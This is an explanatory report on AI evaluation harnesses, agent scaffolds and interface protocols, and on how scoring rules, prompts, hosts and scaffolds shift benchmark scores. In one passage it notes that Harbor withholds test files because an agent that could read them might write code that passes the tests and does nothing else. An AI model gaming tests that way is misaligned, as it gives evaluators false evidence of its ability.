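# Standardisation and fragmentation of AI evaluation harnesses and agent interface protocols

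## What evaluation harnesses and agent protocols do

An evaluation harness is software that feeds test items to an AI system, collects its output, scores it and logs the run. The items usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments use them when testing and regulating AI. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an assessment of 24 benchmarks, describes both uses.

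Many benchmarks ask a model a question and check the answer. Others give the model a computer and a task to complete. The model then needs an agent scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory handling and control loop that let it act. The scaffold may connect to tools, data or other agents through an agent interface protocol, which is a published set of message rules. Two examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent delegate tasks to another. All these parts exist in several incompatible versions, and each of them can change a score.

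### One coding task, from file to score

Suppose a benchmark task is to fix a small Python program that misreads dates written day-first. The steps below follow the format of Harbor, an agent evaluation harness released in November 2025. Other harnesses arrange the same steps differently.

The task starts as a folder. Harbor's *Task Structure* describes a folder that holds a written instruction, a configuration file, a definition of the computer environment, a test script and, optionally, a reference solution. The configuration file sets how long the agent may work, how much processor time and memory it gets, and whether it can reach the internet. The documented example allows 120 seconds, one processor, about two gigabytes of memory and internet access. Whoever chooses these values can affect the result, because an agent that needs three minutes for the date repair will fail under a 120-second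 limit even if its repair would have been good.

The scaffold then turns the instruction into a prompt, adding the reply format it expects, a list of tools and perhaps some advice on planning. Test-makers word this prompt differently, even for tests that need very little wording. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four code libraries present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Only two of the libraries included an instruction to think step by step. Their default temperatures (the setting for how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

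The scaffold then calls the model by sending the prompt to the company that hosts it, along with settings for temperature, reply length and reasoning effort. If the model's weights are public, the tester also chooses the host, and the settings do not always take effect. Epoch AI found hosts that cut replies off below the length they advertised. In another case, Amazon Bedrock, reached through the routing service OpenRouter, never received the correct reasoning-effort setting, so OpenAI's open model gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of effort.

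The model's first reply to the date task will probably be a request to look at the files. A model only produces output, so the scaffold extracts the request from the reply, runs the command and puts the result into the next prompt. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or hits a limit. The tester chooses the tools, the number of turns and what happens when the conversation exceeds the model's working memory. According to Harbor's *Core Concepts*, its reference scaffold, Terminus-2, offers one tool, a terminal session to which the model sends keystrokes. By default, it also summarises the conversation once free space falls to 8,000 tokens (word fragments). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has its own tools. The task file can add more by listing an MCP server.

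The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that Harbor builds from the definition in the task folder, on either the tester's own machine or a rented one. The choice of sandbox usually gets little attention until something fails to start. Infrastructure problems can mean that a score covers only part of a benchmark. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems, which Epoch AI attributes to such problems.

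The scorer runs once the agent stops. Harbor copies the test folder into the sandbox and runs the test script, which writes a number to a reward file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Harbor deliberately waits until then to copy the tests, because an agent that can read them can write code that passes them and does nothing else. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* lists copying tests into the environment image as a common error under the team's earlier format.

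Someone also has to choose what counts as a pass, and sometimes they choose badly. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found a task in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro whose tests looked for log messages and identifiers that the instruction never specified, so a correct solution would fail. When answers are free text, the scorer may itself be a model, which someone also has to choose. The tutorial for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* includes a scorer that by default has the model under test grade its own answers.

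The run leaves a log. Harbor keeps the agent's files and the scorer's files in separate directories and downloads both to the tester's machine. The most useful part is the trajectory, which records the model calls, tool calls and observations in order. A reader can use it to tell whether the date repair failed because the model misunderstood the code or because a software download timed out, while the reward file contains a 0 in both cases. The tester decides whether to publish trajectories.

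Finally, the evaluator averages the marks into a published score, after deciding how many attempts to include and how to handle failed runs. Shi and colleagues ran every combination of benchmark, model and scaffold three times. In its comparison of hosts, Epoch AI retried each failed call up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For the scores on its public benchmarking page, it normally clears all such errors before reporting them. Both policies are reasonable for their purpose, but they would give an unreliable host different scores.

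### Two meanings of "harness"

In the walk-through, the evaluation harness supplied the task and the sandbox and scored the result, while the scaffold controlled what information the model received and what actions it could take as it worked. A tester can replace the Terminus-2 scaffold with Claude Code and still score the date task in the same way.

Recent sources use "harness" for both the scaffold around a model and the software that runs and scores an evaluation. Shi and colleagues report results for "model-harness configurations", in which the harnesses are the scaffolds Terminus-2, Claude Code and their counterparts from OpenAI and Google. But on the project's package page, *harbor 0.27.0*, Shaw (2026) presents Harbor as the official harness for the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. Epoch AI uses both senses in one article, where it defines the scaffold and a few sentences later warns against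 customising "the harness" for each model. A claim that "the harness" changed a score could therefore mean that the agent had better tools or that the scoring was different.

The software also sometimes combines the scaffold with the evaluation harness. Inspect builds an evaluation from a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver can be a single call to the model, Inspect's built-in agent or an outside product such as Claude Code. When the solver is the built-in agent, the scaffold is included in the evaluation harness.

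### Who makes the main harnesses

EleutherAI, an open research group, built the lm-evaluation-harness so that researchers could run any language model on the same inputs with the same code, as it explains in *Evaluating LLMs*. The latest stable release is *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), from May. Its release record, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026), lists contributors from EleutherAI, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and the French company Mistral. According to the package page, dozens of organisations use the harness internally, including NVIDIA and Cohere. But the list of users is undated and still includes Mosaic ML, which Databricks bought in 2023, so it is weak evidence about use in late 2026.

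Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models made HELM to measure models on more than accuracy. Its *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page gives efficiency, bias and toxicity as examples. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the code since 1 June 2026 and will not add features to the software or evaluations to the leaderboards.

The OpenCompass Team (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory develops OpenCompass and describes it in *OpenCompass* as a universal platform for testing language models across many task types. The platform covers the whole workflow from configuration to summary, and the team also runs public leaderboards. OpenCompass remains active, and the team released AgentCompass, another open-source evaluation project, on 30 September 2026.

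The UK government's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs develop Inspect to evaluate the most capable models, including by testing agents in sandboxes. The package page for *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists ten releases in September 2026. Generality Labs, which *inspect-evals 0.22.0* describes as a London nonprofit, maintains the main collection of ready-made benchmarks for Inspect. The collection dates from 2024, and *inspect-evals 0.22.0* credits the Institute, Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute with contributions.

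Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmark tests with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) for companies that build applications on language models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), made by Princeton researchers, runs agents on many benchmarks through one harness and reports each run's cost and performance.

Harbor is the newest of the group. Its makers include Alex Shaw of the Laude Institute and Mike Merrill of Stanford, whom Snorkel AI interviewed in *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team*. The team had earlier released the benchmark Terminal-Bench and were surprised to see people use it to train agents, tune prompts and build their own tests, so they wrote Harbor to make that easier. Shi and colleagues report that by May 2026 Harbor's adapters supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. At least one large outside company has also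 adopted Harbor. Google's site for app programmers, Android Developers (2026), announced on 8 July that its own benchmark had moved to it.

These projects overlap but are not straightforward substitutes. A team comparing small open models on multiple-choice questions has little use for Harbor's containers, and HELM was never primarily a tool for running agents on a file system.

### Reproducibility and comparability

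A result is reproducible if an independent team, using the published details, gets the same result within the stated error. Two scores are comparable if the testers produced them in similar enough ways that the difference can be attributed to the models. A test can easily be reproducible without producing comparable scores.

In a hypothetical case, one laboratory runs Model A on 500 coding tasks, lets it resubmit up to three times after a wrong answer, and reports a score of 62%. A second laboratory runs Model B on the same tasks, allows only one submission per task, and reports 55%. Both publish their code, prompts and settings. An outside team repeats both tests and gets 61% for Model A and 56% for Model B.

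If each of $n$ tasks ends in an independent pass or fail, and the average chance of passing is $p$, then the standard deviation of the score from one rerun to the next is at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which here is about 2.2 percentage points. The outside team's results fall well inside that, so both tests are reproducible. The seven-point gap is also larger than chance would readily produce. But it says nothing firm about which model is better, because Model A had extra submissions and they may account for all of it. (The allowance is realistic. Inspect's own example of a hacking exercise permits three attempts.)

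Scores can also be comparable without being reproducible. For example, a company might run two models through the same private harness under identical settings but publish only the scores, so nobody outside the company could reproduce them.

Testers sometimes care more about measuring a model's best performance than about comparability. Epoch AI considers one standardised scaffold usually enough for comparing models, but argues that testers have to use leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the strongest systems can do. The effort put into drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it may require a different set-up for each model.

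Results have also been hard to reproduce for more ordinary reasons. Most of the benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed did not let others easily replicate their results, and most did not report statistical significance, so a second team has no stated margin of error to compare its results against. Their sample dates from 2024 and includes eight benchmarks for older kinds of AI system. Reproducing results can also become harder over time. The maintainers of HELM warn that parts of it may stop working as model providers change their interfaces and retire old models. A team that can no longer call a model cannot reproduce its results, however much detail was published.

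EleutherAI's documentation is inconsistent about whether results can be compared across papers. The page for version 0.4.12 claims that publicly available prompts ensure "reproducibility and comparability between papers", but in the notes to *lm-eval 0.4.11*, the developers discourage any comparison of runs across papers. The second position looks safer, because a public prompt lets another team repeat a test but does not ensure that two papers use the same prompt or number of attempts.

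### Four things to standardise

People who call for a standard in AI testing may mean a common tool, interface, procedure or record of results.

EleutherAI's original idea was for everyone to run the same program. Even so, two papers can accurately report the same harness and benchmark but have used different prompt formats. In the version 0.5 preview described on EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* page, a tester can change a question set's prompt format by adding a suffix to its name on the command line.

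The procedure is the set of rules for running the test, which cover the prompt, the number of attempts, the time limit and the treatment of errors. Any software could follow it. To choose a procedure, EleutherAI's developers look first for agreement among the people who train language models, then for a clear official implementation, then for agreement among the people who evaluate models. If they find none of these, they pick the option they prefer from the versions in common use. They say they do this to limit the harm from comparisons between papers, which people will make whatever the developers advise.

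An interface is the agreed form in which parts connect. Harbor's reward file is a simple example, since a test script can be written in any way as long as it writes a number to that file. MCP is a similar interface between agents and tools. A shared interface lets testers swap one part for another, but it does not guarantee the same score. Some parts also support only some of an interface. Epoch AI observes that all model providers offer a connection compatible with OpenAI's Chat Completions format, but some, including Anthropic, support only a subset of their own features through it.

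A common record would specify what an evaluation run must save, and in what format, whichever tool produced it. Generality Labs already relies on something like this within the Inspect community, where it asks anyone who finds a fault in one of its benchmarks to upload the logs that demonstrate it. Readers can use a shared record to discover that two tests differed, though it cannot make those tests comparable.

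Any of the four can become a standard formally or de facto. A recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adopts a formal standard through its drafting and approval process. A de facto standard, such as the Chat Completions format, is a standard only because it is widely used. None of the seven harnesses is a formal standard. A government institute publishes Inspect, but publishing software does not make the institute a standards body. The term "official harness" on Harbor's page means only that the benchmark's makers want people to use Harbor.

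De facto standards can also change quickly. Harbor went from version 0.1.0 on 2 November 2025 to version 0.27.0 on 21 November 2026, so if a paper names Harbor without a version number, readers have to guess which version it used.

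## Why the same question set gives different scores

Two testers can give a model the same questions and get different scores because they mark the answers differently, word the prompt differently, or reach the model through different hosts. Each of these choices has moved published scores by several points, and some have changed which model ranked first.

### Three ways to mark one answer

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A harness can compare these probabilities directly, or it can let the model write a reply and look for the answer in the text.

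In an invented example, a model is asked why a sealed bag of crisps swells when someone carries it up a mountain. The prompt lists four choices, of which B is correct, and ends with "Answer:". The table gives made-up probabilities for one model, counting each word and each letter label as one token.

| Choice | Letter | Text after the letter | Full answer | Log probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
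| A. The bag gets warmer | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 | −0.62 |
| B. The air outside presses on the bag less | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | −0.41 |
| C. Crisps give off gas | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.012 | −0.88 |
| D. Gravity is weaker | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.010 | −1.15 |

The probabilities of the four letters add up to only 0.50. The word "The" has a probability of 0.40 as the next token, and other words share the remaining 0.10.

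If the correct answer is B and the model gives that letter the highest probability of the four, a harness that compares only the letters marks the model correct. A harness that compares full answers multiplies each letter's probability by that of the text after it. Answer A can then have the highest total, in which case the harness marks the model wrong. Each extra word multiplies the total by a number below one, which puts long answers at a disadvantage.

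If the harness has the model write a reply, the most likely first word is "The", and the reply might be "The answer is B". A scorer that accepts only a bare letter will mark this wrong, while one that searches the reply for a letter will mark it right. So the same model's response to the same question can be recorded as B, A or no valid answer, depending on which of the three rules the harness uses.

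Harnesses can correct for length by dividing the logarithm of the full answer's probability by the number of tokens in the answer. In the example, this changes the choice back to B. But models split text into tokens differently, so some harnesses divide by the number of characters instead.

Testers can't always choose how to score a model's answers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on three years of developing EleutherAI's harness, reports that many companies' APIs (the interfaces through which outside software calls a model) do not return token probabilities. Testers of those models have to score the text the model generates.

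### The MMLU comparison of 2023

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. MMLU is a set of four-choice questions on 57 subjects. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face looked for the cause.

Its staff put eight models through three programs: the original code from the Berkeley team that made MMLU, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's harness as it stood in January 2023. All three normally put five worked examples before each question. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters, HELM had the model write a letter, and EleutherAI's harness compared full answers. The prompts also differed slightly. For example, EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:". The scores, in per cent, were:

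| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B came third under the original code and HELM but first under EleutherAI's harness. Falcon 7B rose from last under the original code to fifth under EleutherAI's harness. Compared with the original code, EleutherAI's harness also gave strong models lower scores and weak models higher ones, which cut the gap between the best and worst from 38 points to 19.

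The original code and HELM used different rules, yet their scores were within 2.4 points of each other on every model, probably because the five examples had shown the models that they should answer with a letter. The full-answer rule is therefore the most likely reason the harness's scores differed, but the comparison can't prove this because the prompt also changed.

EleutherAI's contributors then changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard. The new version raised LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points.

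Developers went on choosing their own prompts. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) lists model developers' use of non-standard prompts among the obstacles to comparing MMLU scores, with Google's Gemini Ultra as an example. The HELM team responded by creating a leaderboard with one simple prompt format and publishing every raw prompt and prediction on it.

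### Changing only the scoring rule

*Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe et al., 2024) kept the prompt design the same and varied how answers were marked. It tested Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 on four question sets, with no worked examples. It compared OpenCompass's letter rule with three versions of the full-answer rule: uncorrected, corrected per token and corrected per character. EleutherAI's harness reports the uncorrected and per-character versions.

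The paper reports that scores vary by 5 to 26 percentage points between rules. The largest gap is for Llama 2 70B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the model scored 25.1% by letter and 50.8% by uncorrected full answer.

That gap may overstate the rule's usual effect. All four models scored between 22.9% and 25.1% on MedQA when scored by letter, which is close to guessing, even though the largest has ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Either the models could not use the letter format on these questions without examples, or something was wrong with the set-up.

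On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, Llama 2 70B scored 64.8% without the per-character correction and 83.8% with it. EleutherAI's harness outputs both scores as standard, so if a paper names the harness but not the correction, readers can't tell which of two scores 19 points apart it is reporting. On MedQA, however, the correction lowered the same model's score from 50.8% to 47.0%.

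Pimentel and colleagues reported that on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Mistral 7B beat Llama 2 70B by 64.6% to 61.2% under the letter rule but lost by 54.0% to 65.4% under the uncorrected full-answer rule. The first result contradicts their claim that Llama 2 70B beat the other models on every question set.

### Whether to show the choices

A tester also decides whether the prompt lists the answer choices. In the letter format it does, and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer texts.

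Biderman and colleagues tested five models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, in both the cloze and letter formats. GPT-NeoX 20B scored 38.0% in the cloze format and 26.6% in the letter format, while Mixtral 8x7B rose from 56.7% to 81.3%. On the easier questions of ARC-Easy, GPT-NeoX fell from 72.4% to 26.5%, about what guessing would give. They suggest that if the letter format had been the norm when EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX, researchers might have blamed the training data and wasted many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

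*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a written standard from the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle such choices. It begins with conflicts between published scores. Meta's model card gave Llama 3 8B 78.6% on ARC-Challenge, while the Open LLM Leaderboard gave it 60.2%. Both used 25 examples, but Meta had the model choose an answer letter, while the leaderboard used the cloze format, which scores the text of each answer. The older Llama 2 13B was almost level with Llama 3 8B on the leaderboard, at 59.4%, but 11 points behind it by Meta's figures.

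OLMES covers ten multiple-choice sets and fixes the exact prompt, five hand-picked examples and the correction for each set. On three of the sets, it corrects for how common an answer's wording is:

$$\ln \frac{P(a\mid q)}{P(a\mid u)}$$

Here $a$ is the answer text, $q$ is the prompt with the question, and $u$ is the word "Answer:" alone. "Bathtub", for example, is more likely than "Whirlpool bath" regardless of the question, and dividing by $P(a\mid u)$ removes that advantage.

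OLMES requires testers to run both the letter and cloze formats and keep the higher score, because models learn to handle letters partway through training. When Gu and colleagues tracked one 7-billion-parameter model, its MMLU answers in the letter format were no better than chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, though its cloze scores had shown progress before then. Llama 3 70B, by contrast, scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and only 69.0% with cloze. Either format alone would therefore misrepresent some models. However, under this rule two models' scores may come from different formats, and keeping the higher of two noisy scores favours models whose two scores are close.

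The same answers can get different MMLU scores depending on the averaging method, and even people trying to standardise the procedure disagreed about which to use. Biderman and colleagues regard the average over all questions as correct because the official script computes it, and they warn that the choice can move results by several points. Gu and colleagues follow Meta in averaging the scores of the 57 subjects, and they find that the choice seldom matters much.

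EleutherAI's harness now reports standard errors by default and keeps each task's prompt in a configuration file that testers can share. The Allen Institute's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows the OLMES rules for multiple-choice questions. It applies them within a software framework also called OLMES, with the S now standing for "System".

The original standard covered only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Testing finished models often involves scoring generated text, which needs its own rules. *OpenCompass* lists several scoring methods that different benchmarks use, including pattern matching, word overlap with a reference answer and scoring by another model.

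### Reaching the model

Testing an open model usually also involves choosing a host to run it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* ranks this choice as the largest source of variation in tests of open models, apart from the scaffold in agent tests. By comparison, when Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That difference is not statistically significant with 198 questions, and scores varied about as much between runs with the same settings.

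The same model can score differently on different hosts, partly because some hosts set lower token limits. Reasoning models write long working before they answer, so a reply that is cut off too early contains no answer to mark. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needed more than 32,000 tokens to be evaluated properly on GPQA-Diamond, and it dropped several hosts from that test because their limits were lower. It also lost some replies to a ten-minute timeout. Epoch AI found that hosts served the newly released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

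The interface can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites a claim by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, through MiniMax's own interface than through the common Chat Completions format. MiniMax was reporting on its own product, but a gap is plausible because the common format may leave out features the model relies on. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that hosts also differed in late 2025, including in the length of text they accepted and how well they supported standard interfaces. The researchers work for the company that collected the data, and they did not measure accuracy.

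Hosts can also save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits (quantisation). *Forty Questions* (2026), an October audit of 104 hosted versions of 14 open models, lists declared formats from 16 bits down to 4, and some hosts declare nothing. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) measured 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, and the six 8-bit versions averaged nine points below the thirteen 16-bit ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the full range as 12.5 points, and because the AIME has only 30 problems, so the 9.5-point range is about three problems.

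A difference between hosts doesn't prove that one of them has damaged the model. *DiFR* (2025) compared five hosted copies of Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy on 2,000 prompts, and some diverged from it much more than others. Heavy quantisation could explain this, but so could a harmless difference in the chat template, the standard text that a host wraps around each prompt. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) identifies the inference engine, the software that runs the model, as another source of variation.

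The tester also sets the temperature. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. This changes the expected score as well as the noise. A model that gives the right letter a probability of 0.6 on every question will score about 60% at temperature 1 and 100% at temperature 0. If it gives the right letter 0.4 and one wrong letter 0.6, it will score about 40% at temperature 1 and zero at temperature 0. *GYROval* (2026) quotes Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can reduce the variance of a score by adding bias.

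With closed models, the main difficulty is knowing which version is running. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven systems in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the nearest versions available by API. The matches were only approximate because the companies do not generally reveal which version produces a chat reply. An API score may therefore be a poor guide to the product most people use.

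### What a pinned configuration fixes

To pin a configuration, a tester records the harness version, prompt, examples, scoring rule, averaging method, temperature, token limit, host and model version, and repeats them exactly. Epoch AI does roughly this, running its own tests in Inspect with consistent, documented settings across models. Pinning removes the differences in the MMLU comparison and in *Beyond Metrics*, because they all came from code and text the tester controls.

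Some random variation remains even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how many requests the host processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then changes too. *GYROval* reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. With software that makes the calculation independent of how many requests are processed together, all 1,000 replies were identical. But such software cuts processing speed by about a third, and hosted APIs do not guarantee that they use it.

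*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation in token probabilities. It was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so questions on which a model is uncertain are the most susceptible to it.

Using a model to judge answers adds another source of variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the judge model's verdicts varied even when its version was fixed and its temperature was 0. It recommends running the judge at least five times for any published leaderboard entry, and treating neighbouring models as tied if the difference between their scores could be noise.

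A host or developer can also change how a model behaves without changing its name. *KBF* (2026) repeatedly tested hosted models against their own earlier answers. By the ninth week, the mismatch rate for one of eleven reference models, a version of Qwen3.5, had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%. The researchers reproduced the shift on the developer's official API, which makes it less likely that this one result among eleven was chance. Sometimes only the prompt changes. *Dating the Model* (2026) traces some variation to the current date, which some systems insert into the prompt without showing the tester.

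Repeating a pinned test also does not show how much the score depends on the particular questions. The standard error in EleutherAI's harness estimates how much the score might change with a fresh set of similar questions. Biderman and colleagues explain that this is separate from the variation between reruns, so a tester who wants to report both has to measure each one.

Using the same question format for every model does not mean that the format suits them all. In the reported results for ARC-Challenge, Mistral 7B scores about 10 points higher than Falcon 7B with the cloze format and more than 46 points higher with the letter format.

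## How the software around an agent changes its score

In an agent test, the scaffold affects every step of the model's work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved scores far more than changing the model did. Shi and colleagues found the opposite in a much larger study. The results differ mainly because the first study compared models of similar ability, while the second compared models of very different ability.

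### What a scaffold decides

A scaffold runs the model in a loop. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, write one turn of the loop as:

$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the run at step $t$, including the history, the files and the remaining budget. The procedure $C$ selects the text $c_t$ that the model $\pi$ receives, and the model outputs an action $a_t$. The procedure $U$ carries out the action, collects the result $o_t$ and updates the state. The procedure $T$ determines when the run stops.

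The model's only input is $c_t$, so it can use an earlier step only if the scaffold includes that step in the text. In long runs, many scaffolds include only a summary of the older steps. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time, and limited its input to 65,536 tokens to make summaries necessary. On browser tasks such as resolving an insurance denial, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded in 44% of runs. Without summaries, its history exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 runs and its success rate fell by 39 percentage points.

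The scaffold also determines which tools a model can use. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 out of 100 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and 25.9 in another, Goose. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, while in Goose the model is supposed to read text files through the command line. In 261 Goose runs that the researchers inspected, Qwen called non-existent tools 69 times, and 68 of those calls were attempts to read a file. Other models switched to the command line. The bad calls affected only 33 tasks, so they explain only part of the gap. In some other runs, Qwen worked out the right decisions but never wrote the files.

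The scaffold also has to handle errors. If the model sends a malformed tool request or a command times out, the scaffold can try again, show the model the error or give up. Zhang and colleagues built one scaffold that never retried a failed tool call and two that made up to three attempts.

Stopping rules matter because a run that ends without an answer scores nothing. On clinical calculations with Qwen3.6, the scaffold ZeroClaw hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 runs, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex usually produced an answer. To check whether this was typical, Wang and colleagues compared scores only on questions that a model had answered in every scaffold. Scores on these questions usually differed between scaffolds by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of questions answered differed by up to 0.54.

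A scaffold can handle so much of a task that the choice of model barely affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited ComtradeBench, a test in which agents collect records from an unreliable data service. Its scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result without involving the model. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer was also flawed because it never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. After the researchers left retries, duplicate removal and submission to the model and corrected the scorer, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1.

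### Separating the model from the scaffold

Let $B(m,h)$ be the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$. Zhang and colleagues define two variances:

$$\mathrm{HV}(m) = \mathrm{Var}_h[B(m,h)], \qquad \mathrm{MV}(h) = \mathrm{Var}_m[B(m,h)]$$

HV measures how much one model's score varies across scaffolds (the H stands for "harness", which here means a scaffold). MV measures how much scores vary across models in one scaffold.

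In an invented example, two models take the same test in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 64 | 63 |
| Model B | 54 | 68 | 61 |
| Average | 58 | 66 | 62 |

Model A leads by eight points in scaffold X, and Model B leads by four in scaffold Y. Readers of a leaderboard that used only one scaffold would see a clear ranking and could not tell that the other scaffold reverses it.

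HV is 1 for Model A and 49 for Model B, an average of 25. MV is 16 in scaffold X and 4 in scaffold Y, an average of 10. To find out where this variation comes from, each score can be split into four parts:

$$B(m,h) = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

The overall average $\mu$ is 62. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is +1 for A and −1 for B, and the scaffold effect $\beta_h$ is −4 for X and +4 for Y. Adding these up predicts a score of 59 for Model A in scaffold X. The actual score is 62, so the interaction $\gamma_{mh}$, the part the two separate effects don't explain, is +3. It is +3 or −3 in every cell. The average squared effect is 1 for the model, 16 for the scaffold and 9 for the interaction.

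Wang and colleagues prove that, in a complete grid like this one, the interaction between scaffold and model counts towards both average HV and average MV. In the example, the average HV of 25 is the scaffold's own variance of 16 plus 9 from the interaction, and the average MV of 10 is the model's own variance of 1 plus the same 9. The ratio of HV to MV is therefore only 2.5, although the scaffold's own variance is 16 times the model's.

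When two models are each tested with the same two harnesses, their ranking reverses between harnesses exactly when the interaction between model and harness is larger than the model effect. The model effect is small when the models have similar ability, so even a modest interaction can reverse their order.

If each cell comes from a single run, the measured interaction also includes random variation, and testers have to repeat runs to separate the two.

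### Evidence that scaffolds matter more

Zhang and colleagues claim that scaffolds often matter as much as models, or more, on long tasks when the models are leading ones of similar ability. They first cite scores from a leaderboard run by the company Morph. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is almost twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models in SEAL.

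Epoch AI reported that scores on SWE-bench Verified differed between scaffolds by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. HAL, the Princeton leaderboard for agents, shows larger gaps on a small version of the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software repair, and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. The gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

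Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons cannot show which part of a scaffold makes the difference, because different teams built the scaffolds with different budgets. HAL's gaps are also partly to be expected, because it compares a specialised tool with a general one.

They therefore ran their own experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It used three models and three scaffolds, with two runs of each combination. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history and did not retry failed tools. The improved one summarised older steps, offered a smaller set of tools and retried. The full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier point in the run. The average percentages of tasks solved were:

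| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Average HV was 7.8 times average MV. Splitting the variance in the nine scores as in the invented example attributes about 88% of it to the scaffold, 3% to the model and 10% to the interaction between them.

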